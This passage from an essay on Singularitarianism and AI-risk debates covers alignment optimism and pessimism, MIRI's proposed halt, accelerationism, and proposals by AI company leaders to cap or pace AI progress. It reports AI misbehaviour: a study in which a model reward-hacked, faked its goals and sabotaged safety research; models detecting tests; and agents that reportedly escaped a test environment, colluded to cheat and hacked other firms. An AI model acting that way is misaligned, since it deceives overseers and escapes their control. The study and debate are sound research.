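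| How sudden will it be? | Designers should assume weeks or hours | Perhaps very fast, but without large jumps relative to the resources used |
| What should people work on? | The design of a mind unlike any existing program | Current models and their near successors |
| How would they discover a mistake? | Partly from the AI itself, if it wanted to correct its errors | Testers get past a safeguard, or a model fails an evaluation |

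Alignment researchers kept the movement's belief that machines could surpass people, its interest in feedback loops and its fear that a capable system might deceive its makers. They did not have to share its hope for superintelligence, because someone who thinks nobody should ever build one can run the same experiments as someone who wants one next year.

### From ordinary iteration to MIRI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls alignment an open scientific problem. More than 100 independent experts wrote it, with an advisory panel that included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but that these abilities were improving. They thought progress until 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

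According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the experts' views on how likely a loss of control is vary widely. The evidence in the safety report dates from before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of 2026.

The most optimistic people in the field expect ordinary trial and error to be enough. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay, "AI Is Easy to Control", that developers have far more power over a neural network than anyone has over a person, because they can read and change every number inside it and run it in as many test situations as they like. Christiano is less confident, and in the same year put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic, and believes that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and kill everyone.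 MIRI shares his pessimism and now puts most of its effort into policy.

Optimists and MIRI, at opposite ends of the debate, disagree about whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Optimists expect a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, so that every step requires only a small extrapolation. MIRI thinks one step differs from the rest because it produces the first system that could defeat its makers, who could not repeat the test if it went badly.

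The optimists are probably right about most faults, since most will show up while people can still fix them. Their argument is much weaker for a fault that appears only when a system can get away with it. But MIRI's position is hard to test, because good behaviour in a weak system would be little evidence for or against it.

Alignment results need more checking than they get. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but only four reported worst-case results. The study is very small and had only one assessor, but Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with independent checks is unlikely to exceed 28%.

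### Experiments on alignment by default

By training a model in two slightly different ways and comparing the results, researchers can now test part of the hope that AI will be aligned by default.

Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in November 2025. In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL", MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about how to cheat at programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process, choosing ones whose automatic graders they knew the model could fool.

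The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but without being trained to, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to those tasks. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and pretended to have better goals than its private reasoning suggested. When the researchers asked it to help with safety research, it tried to undermine the work in 12% of attempts.

Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The researchers got better results with a much simpler change, adding a line to the training instructions that said cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that the model no longer associated cheating with being the sort of system that does harm.

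This is strong evidence that good conduct depends on the details of training, and it counts against confidence in alignment by default. But the researchers found the fault and an easy remedy by experimenting, which is how the optimists expect progress to happen. They also supplied the information about cheating and chose the vulnerable tasks themselves, so their figures don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way.

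Even a small remaining rate of misconduct matters if people use a model very often. Navaie notes that most of the AI field might consider a success rate of 99.9% excellent. But if each run had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

That may be tolerable for a spreadsheet, but not for a task in which one failure would be irreversible.

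Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. A model that passes may be honest, or it may have behaved well partly because it detected the test. A superintelligence might recognise every test, in which case its test results would not show how it would behave elsewhere.

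## Build, slow down or ban: Singularitarian positions since 2022

If tests can't show how a superintelligence would behave, people who expect one have to decide what to do without that knowledge. Since 2022 their proposals have ranged from building it as fast as possible to banning it worldwide. Few of them call themselves Singularitarians, though David Wood does so on his business card.

### David Wood's stance

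Wood's "Singularitarian Stance", which appears on the website of Transpolitica, makes six claims about AGI:

1. It is possible.
2. It could arrive within a few decades.
3. It would fundamentally change human existence.
4. Once it began to emerge, people would find it very hard to control.
5. Some of the possible outcomes would be terrible for people.
6. Others would be extremely good.

Four of these claims are only about what could happen, so a person can accept them without expecting AGI soon or thinking it will probably go well. The claims about impact and control are bolder. Wood supports the impact claim by pointing out that one species now decides the fate of all the others and that a few software platforms have driven weaker rivals out of business. He thinks the first company with an AGI might become the richest on the planet, and the first army to use one could force the others to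 surrender. These examples assume that one developer gets far ahead of the rest, which Hanson disputed in 2008.

Wood won't name a date. He tells the story of Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of his time. In April 1902, a journalist asked Kelvin whether an airship could cross the Atlantic. Kelvin said it could not, and that no balloon or aeroplane would ever be a practical success. The Wright brothers showed their aeroplane to large crowds in 1908, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919, only 17 years after the interview. Wood concludes that a single breakthrough in AI could likewise let researchers make a century's progress in ten years.

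The example shows that a great expert can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens. Suppose that experts who confidently predict failure are mistaken only 5% of the time. Someone who looks through 100 such predictions, each independent of the others, would still find at least one mistake with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Kelvin said that flight was impossible, not that it was far off, so his mistake counts more against people who think AGI can't exist than against people who expect it in 2150. People have also predicted AI too early, as Good did with his guess of 1978. But Wood needs to show only that nobody can rule out an early date or guarantee a latest one, and one example is enough for that.

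Wood also gives four objections to the idea that a superintelligence would have "superethics". One is that clever people in politics, business and crime are often not good people. A believer in superethics can reply that humans differ too little in intelligence for this to tell us much. Another is that an AGI's idea of the best ethics might allow it to kill large numbers of people painlessly, as builders destroy ant colonies. The believer can reply that if the AGI's ethics really is better, people are mistaken. Yudkowsky took this reply seriously in 2001, when he wrote that if superintelligences broke people up for their atoms, they might be right, and people who understood the reasons would agree to die.

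Wood's other two objections don't depend on moral philosophy. Even if a perfect AGI would be kind, the ones people build may have faults that appear only in unfamiliar situations. Developers might also stop an AGI from acting on its own judgement, for instance with an anti-hacking measure that prevents it from refusing an order. The objection about faults is the strongest of the four, because it holds even if superethics exists. The objection about refusing orders raises a problem for every side, because an AGI that can refuse a harmful order can also refuse correction, and nobody yet knows how to allow only the good refusals.

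Wood's stance differs from the Principles of 2000 on almost every practical question.

| Question | Yudkowsky's Principles, 2000 to 2001 | Wood's stance |
|---|---|---|
| What makes someone a Singularitarian? | Acting to increase the chance of a Singularity | Holding a set of views about AGI |
| Is superintelligence desirable? | Yes, and perhaps even if it killed everyone | It could be, if people design it well |
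| Should people hurry? | Yes, to finish before nanotechnological weapons | He makes no case for speed, and wants people to prevent the damage before AGI exists |
| Should anyone restrict development? | No, because bans hand the work to worse people | Yes, with standards for responsible development and ways to enforce them |
| Would it be good without effort? | It would "probably" be super-ethical, though perhaps not kind | Nobody should count on it |

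The standards come from Wood's "Singularity Principles", which Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* divides into four areas: analysing the goals and likely outcomes of a technology, deciding what features a good solution should have, ensuring responsible development, and updating and enforcing the recommendations. Wood has since argued on his blog, in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025), that the few humans who will control systems close to AGI deserve as much attention as misaligned superintelligence does.

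### MIRI's call for a halt

Yudkowsky has moved much further from the Principles than Wood has. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication first. It wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until researchers understood such systems far better. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

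Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that companies don't write the goals of a modern AI. Companies adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and many different goals would lead to the same behaviour during training. In their view, the system is therefore unlikely to end up with the goals its makers wanted. They expect a superintelligence to pursue its goals with resources that people need to live, leaving nobody alive to correct the mistake. They think this would happen even if a careful, well-meaning company built it.

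The book proposes that nobody be allowed to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. It would also ban research into more efficient AI methods, because a limit on chips would otherwise weaken every year. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, after ten years eight chips could do what once took more than 8,000.

In the Principles, Yudkowsky called suppressing the development of dangerous technologies "suicide". He now wants governments to do exactly that. The best objection to his plan is one he made himself in 2000, that countries obeying a ban may leave the work to rogue states. Today he replies that nobody can win by cheating, because a superintelligence would kill the cheats too. He can add that a secret project would need advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and data centres, which are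 hard to hide.

This reply works for the hardware. But a government has a reason to keep the agreement only if it believes superintelligence would be fatal. A government that thinks it could control superintelligence would see everyone else's restraint as an opportunity. So the treaty depends on persuading the leaders of a few powerful countries of the danger, as well as on inspecting their data centres.

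A year after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's name on LessWrong) and Sabien (2026) wrote a LessWrong post of the same name about how the book had aged. They think events in the summer of 2026 support their case. That summer, groups of AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on their tasks and hacked into other companies.

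Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. The estimate combines two others:

P(everyone dies within ten years) = P(someone builds it in time) × P(everyone dies, if someone does)

Anyone who takes the book's title literally puts the last term close to 1. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how likely someone is to build a superintelligence within the decade, and a successful treaty would lower it. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, which shows that he is sincere but adds no evidence that he is right.

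### Accelerationists

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, began among pseudonymous writers on Twitter in 2022. The best known, Beff Jezos, is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Its supporters argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy. In their view, life does this, intelligence does it better, and free markets help intelligence spread. They conclude that people should help this process along, and they have no special attachment to biological minds.

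The argument is weak, because a tendency in nature is not necessarily good. Tumours, for example, also capture energy. And if the universe guaranteed the result, nobody would need a movement to bring it about.

The investor Marc Andreessen made a more practical case in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), which cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He argues that nearly everything that has made people richer and healthier came from technology, and that slowing AI will cause deaths it could have prevented. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". Yudkowsky had also counted the deaths caused by delay, and the same answer applies here. A year's delay would save more lives than it would lose if it reduced the risk of extinction by even one percentage point.

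Andreessen would answer that the risk is far lower. In another essay that year, he wrote that AI is not alive, has no goals, and will no more decide to kill people than a toaster will. Wood's example of a cruise missile is a good response, because a missile can track and kill its target without being alive or conscious. Modern AI agents also pursue goals in the only sense that matters here, since they keep choosing actions that lead to a particular result.

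David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, has a narrower objection to new rules. He told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He thinks companies that want to slow down can do so, and he would rather make them pay for the harm their products cause than have officials approve each model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary accidents. It gives them much less reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would be many times what they could pay, and no reason to prevent one that nobody would survive to sue over.

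### AI as humanity's successor

Some people expect AI to replace humanity and think this would be acceptable, or even good. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in 1988, and Yudkowsky's "Shiva-Singularity" of 2000 was a grim version of the same idea. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains machines through rewards, defended a more optimistic version in a 2023 talk on "AI succession". He argued that the most intelligent beings will eventually hold the most power, that people cannot prevent this for ever, and that they should prepare for it as parents prepare to hand over to their children.

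The main difficulty with the comparison to children is that parents usually share a great deal with their children, including the capacity to enjoy life, while a machine that fills the universe with park benches shares nothing that people care about. It may not even be conscious. Two experts quoted by Fortune disagree about this. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to take the possibility of conscious AI seriously fairly soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that AIs feel nothing and must stay that way. If Suleyman is right about the machines that replace humanity, nobody would be left to enjoy the universe, however much intelligence it contained.

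Defenders of succession can reply that people should hand over only to a worthy successor, one that is conscious and cares about good things. This position is better but undermines the case for replacing anybody. Developers who could build a machine with those values could presumably also build one that left people alone, and that machine would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth. The reply also leaves open who may agree to the handover on behalf of eight billion people. Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism required Singularitarians to share humanity's fate but not to get its consent.

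### Altman's change of mind about limits

The heads of the largest AI companies are building towards superintelligence and, since September 2026, have also been asking for limits on it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his position the most. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that the takeoff had started but people would experience it as a series of manageable changes. He wanted developers to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not propose a limit on how intelligent it could become.

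On 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its isolated test environment, and had lost ground to competitors as a result. That is its answer to people like Sacks, who say a worried company can slow down by itself.

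OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says AI should give people more power over their lives, and treats this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Altman and Brockman also warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were far beyond their understanding, which goes further than the usual worry about bad goals. People would have no way of checking that such an AI truly wanted what they want, so they could not rely on its alignment in place of control. Altman has also asked whose values it would be aligned to if "different parts of humanity disagree".

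The measure they suggest is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words it is

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gives four words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A lower number means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

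Perplexity is a poor measure for comparing machines with people, although it is easy to calculate and hard to dispute. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, including models that could do little else. Later training can also make a model much better at planning or hacking without improving its perplexity at all. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is a more sensible test. But as Constantin notes, they don't say where that threshold should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

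In a podcast interview released on 6 December, Altman said that people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity". He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", but *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he regretfully came to support a cap, because his confidence that AI could improve itself without limits and without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". He doesn't think the cap has to last for ever, "because I think people will get smarter", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

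This resembles Kurzweil's hope that people will keep up with machines by improving themselves. It also raises a problem that neither man has solved. If only a few people enhance their minds, a limit tied to the cleverest humans would rise beyond what everyone else could understand.

### Amodei and the argument about pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set off the autumn's debate in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up AI research across the industry since about that summer. The second was that the agents that escaped from OpenAI had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed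 first giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally negotiating with authoritarian governments.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody would have known how to use the time. He writes that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Because current models can deceive people and act on their own, he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This view is in tension with the paper he co-wrote in 2016, which proposed experiments on far simpler systems. He could fairly answer that such research was useful but didn't justify stopping all other work.

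His second essay, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a new model, let government agencies or licensed testers examine it, and allow the government to block training or release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. Yudkowsky used the same worry about authoritarian states to defend Nonsuppression in 2000, but he no longer believes the argument.

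The most original part of the law is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after developing a much stronger model, a company could not use it to improve the next one. A fixed minimum time between generations rules out a mathematical singularity. If each doubling in Yudkowsky's 1996 series took at least 60 days, growth would settle at about six doublings a year, or 64-fold. With a 90-day minimum, it would settle at about four, or 16-fold. Both rates would still be extraordinarily fast, and they assume that each model is only twice as capable as the last, when a company could try to make each step larger.

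In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) reaches a similar view using a much more detailed model. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a longer slowdown. The table gives the group's median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
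| 60 to 90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 day wait, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks. The group estimates that this postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

Lifland mainly objects that Amodei expects too much from slowing down in one country. The group thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan addresses Amodei's fear of authoritarian states better than a permanent one-sided halt would, but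 it still gives up part of the lead at the start and requires governments to recognise in time that the talks have failed.

Others doubt that Amodei should be leading the discussion at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself. That objection was strong against the September plan, which relied heavily on companies cooperating, but is weaker against the November plan, which would let the government stop them.

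Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly ones that anyone can download and alter. Amodei could instead reply that his rules target the few companies with the most powerful models. Both answers are reasonable, but they conflict, because rules that cover small models would also burden small companies.

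The other large companies have said similar things. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis supported the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI, and that Suleyman sees "no path forward without regulation". The companies had also signed a voluntary agreement at the White House in September. By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could not point to any new laws.

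### The 2025 statement, the 2026 letter and public opinion

Many people who would not call themselves Singularitarians have also taken a position on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a "Statement on Superintelligence", whose early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence* contrasts this proposed ban with the institute's 2023 letter, which called only for a six-month pause to let safety research catch up.

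Critics can object that scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe unless somebody builds something close to it. Supporters can answer that the ban still lets scientists study weaker systems. Whether that would be enough depends on how well the findings apply to stronger systems, and the signatories have no common view on this.

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that AI company employees published in July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to stop. The signatures carry some weight because the signatories know the systems well and many would lose money if their companies slowed down, though the letter can't show what colleagues who didn't sign believe.

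The Future of Life Institute also polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, while only 5% supported fast development without regulation. Chance alone would rarely move the first figure by more than about two percentage points in a sample of that size. The wording matters more, because "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with and the 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop for good. The institute was also campaigning for a ban at the time. The poll is decent evidence that few Americans wanted a race, but little evidence of how much they would give up to prevent one.

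### Who accepts the label

Wood accepts the label "singularitarian" and hopes that many more people will. His essay *Against Contractionism* discusses TESCREAL, an acronym that critics use to group several futurist movements. In it, he calls himself a transhumanist but not a longtermist. The e/acc writers have their own label, and Altman prefers "accelerationist". MIRI dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013.

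The strict definition of 2000 would classify these people very differently. Wood holds the beliefs and uses the name, but he asks people to meet conditions first and does not work to bring the Singularity closer. Altman runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence and says it should benefit everyone, so he fits the definition much better than Wood. Even Yudkowsky might still qualify in one respect, because the Principles counted enhanced humans as a route to the Singularity, and he and Soares suggest in their book that people could use the time gained by a ban to make humans more intelligent.

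## Accounts of the movement as religion, ideology and social network

Sceptics mostly argue about whether Singularitarians are right. Other critics ask why people came to believe in a singularity and who gains from the belief. Some see the movement as a religion, some as a political ideology, and some as a network of people who share forums, employers and funders.

### The comparison with religion

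The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven at the end of time. John Horgan repeated the phrase in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008) and concluded that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision".

Horgan drew part of his case from neuroscience, citing the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who held that every brain is unique and changes constantly with experience, which would make a brain very hard to copy. Horgan found the yearning for transcendence understandable, but wanted engineers and scientists to work on problems such as poverty and climate change.

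People who badly want something may believe in it on thin evidence. This is a fair warning about Kurzweil, who would be 97 in 2045 and hopes to be alive then. It applies less well to Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison more carefully in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read popular science books, chiefly by Moravec and Kurzweil, alongside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He also did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and in the virtual world Second Life. He found three features of the ancient writings in the modern books.

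| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the present world | The faithful suffer under unjust powers | The mind is stuck in a slow body that will die |
| A perfect world to come | God establishes a new kingdom | Intelligence spreads through the universe |
| New bodies | The dead rise in purified bodies | People copy their minds into machines or merge with them |

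Geraci also argued that such promises helped roboticists win prestige and funding. His parallels are close, but in the ancient texts God guarantees the ending, and most Singularitarians have no equivalent guarantee.

Kurzweil comes nearest to religion. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that he traces his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, describes the growth of order as the purpose of technological change, and calls the Singularity our "destiny". When a documentary-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini also identify a forerunner, the historian Henry Adams, who early in the twentieth century extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal production and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

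Other believers disliked the mysticism and dropped Kurzweil's vocabulary. Fisher and Severini doubt that these believers also dropped its underlying assumption that history is heading toward a particular end. But they credit Bostrom with a more modest position. He thinks a "posthuman" future is likely only if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible, and he admits that either condition could fail, which makes his claim less like a prophecy.

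Vagueness is another reason for suspicion. Lindsay (2025) notes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that definitions of AGI range from human-level ability to a new transhuman form of life. A prediction that AGI will arrive can't be proved wrong if the term is defined that loosely. Believers can meet this objection by fixing the terms in advance, as Kurzweil did in his bet with Kapor.

A definition of religious belief can easily be too wide, however. An article from the Social Science Research Council on talk of an AI apocalypse quotes the historian Frederick Baumgartner, who defines millennialism as belief in a coming transformation of society "after which all things will be changed". Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both fit this definition, but so would an eighteenth-century writer who correctly predicted what steam engines would do to work and cities.

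Yudkowsky's principle of Ultratechnology ruled out mystical methods in 2000, though people can behave religiously without meaning to. A better reply is that true beliefs can resemble religious ones too. How much the resemblance should count depends on how much more common it is among false predictions than among true ones:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(resemblance, if true) / P(resemblance, if false)

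Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2045, or odds of 3 to 7, and thinks false predictions resemble religion twice as often as true ones. If they decide this prediction resembles religion, their odds should fall to 3 to 14, or about 18%. That is a large drop, but it is far from refuting the prediction, and nobody has measured how much more often false predictions resemble religion.

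At least one church of AI exists. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future in California in 2015 to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He closed it in 2021 and gave its money, about $170,000, to a civil rights fund. The sum had not changed since 2017, which suggests that the church had few donors. Levandowski reopened it in 2023 and said that a couple of thousand people wanted a spiritual connection with AI. Some observers had wondered whether the church was a joke or a way to save tax. The church's small size suggests that few people who expect superintelligence want to worship it.

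### Transhumanist stories and the TESCREAL thesis

Critics who call the movement an ideology look at what its ideas lead people to accept. In 2021 the political theorist Apolline Taillandier published a study of the stories transhumanists tell about the future, and took its title from Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity". She read the stories as political thought, whereas most readers had treated them as forecasts.

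The *Singularitarian Principles* show why the movement's texts are worth reading closely. Yudkowsky wrote that somebody would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence. Anyone who accepted these as the only two outcomes had already given up on governments preventing both, perhaps without noticing. Close reading can reveal this choice, but not which outcome is more likely.

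*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines the language of AI executives and describes a doctrine that technology drives social change, that this change is progress, and that technical methods solve problems better than any others. Someone who believes this will tend to see political disputes as engineering tasks.

The best-known account of this kind comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who in 2023 coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven outlooks: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists, like many Extropians, hope that intelligent life will spread through space. Rationalists are a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great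 moral weight to people who will live far in the future.

Torres was a member of these circles for ten years. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), they recall working as a research assistant on Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in April 2024. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they used three kinds of evidence: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and on funding between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They argue that the seven outlooks share an ancestry, many members, and a belief that AGI will bring either utopia or doom. They also find discriminatory attitudes throughout the community, including a preoccupation with IQ, and count tens of billions of dollars in support from current and former billionaires.

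Transhumanism links the movement to eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the 1990s, a second wave of thinkers hoped that genetic engineering could improve people within a single generation, and rejected any connection with the earlier eugenicists. Gebru and Torres doubt that the two groups were so separate. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.

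Globaia, an organisation that has published a digest of the paper, dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Good described the intelligence explosion between those dates, and his argument does not depend on any claim about human heredity. Where an idea came from is also a poor test of whether it is true. Galton developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression too, and nobody rejects them because of what he hoped to do with them.

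The movement's intellectual ancestry may be a better guide to its members' attitudes than to whether their claims are true. If people who build AI treat IQ as a measure of human worth, that is a good reason not to let them choose a superintelligence's values, even if they are right about takeoff.

### What caused the race to build AGI

In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres also argues that the profit motive explains at most half of the race to build AGI. In their account, Google and Microsoft invested to make money, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the goal because of TESCREAL ideas. Torres thinks that without those ideas, people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today.

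The history supports much of this. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky helped connect them with Thiel. Torres adds more recent evidence from a *New York Times* profile. According to the profile, Amodei told a friend at Princeton in 2007 about Kurzweil's book and said that the Singularity could happen in their lifetimes.

It is harder to show what would have happened without the movement. I. J. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine decades before DeepMind existed, and companies would still have had commercial reasons to make useful language models more general. The movement probably affected who founded the leading companies and how early they started, but it is much less certain that the pursuit of AGI depended on it.

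### The objection that the bundle joins opponents

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan argues that Torres treats people who oppose one another as believers in a single doctrine. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI research, while Andreessen thinks delaying it kills people. Although the essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan grants that the TESCREAL label has a use. Both men assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

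However, people can share the assumptions of a debate without sharing a creed. An effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

Gebru and Torres partly answer this by saying that their thesis concerns the ideas driving the race, not every person in it. In Hendrix's interview, Torres mentions contacts at DeepMind who work on specific problems and reject the TESCREAL outlook. On the quarrel between the two sides, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, quotes Torres as saying that accelerationists and effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Torres maintains that even the most extreme pessimists want AGI as soon as possible, and that their only objection is that people aren't ready for it.

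This answer works for the distant future but not for policy. If people won't be ready for decades, as Yudkowsky may well think, he and Andreessen will want opposite laws for all that time. Their shared wish to settle other galaxies does very little to help a legislator decide whether to limit computer chips.

Torres points out that some writers on existential risk use "humanity" to include any worthy descendants, even machines or heavily altered people. *Homo sapiens* could then disappear without what they would call human extinction. A voter who hears that a group wants to prevent extinction would probably want to know this. But not everyone who talks about human extinction uses the term this way, and MIRI's warning that everyone will die is about people living now.

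Brennan thinks the dispute is about facts. Whether someone puts AI or climate change first depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years, whatever they think about people in the distant future. A longtermist who thought AI harmless would have no special reason to worry about it.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. They say that nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list its uses, so developers should build only systems with defined uses. Navaie, who writes from the side of alignment research, agrees that testing is difficult, because the possible inputs to a general-purpose system are effectively endless and no finite set of tests can establish how often it fails. However, he concludes that researchers should document and check their safety claims much more strictly.

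### How the AI safety community forms and pays for itself

Shazeda Ahmed began studying AI safety in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into it. She had met people interested in AI safety as a graduate student at Berkeley and saw them as close-knit but outside the mainstream. She wanted to know what the money would change.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) treats the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the field's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

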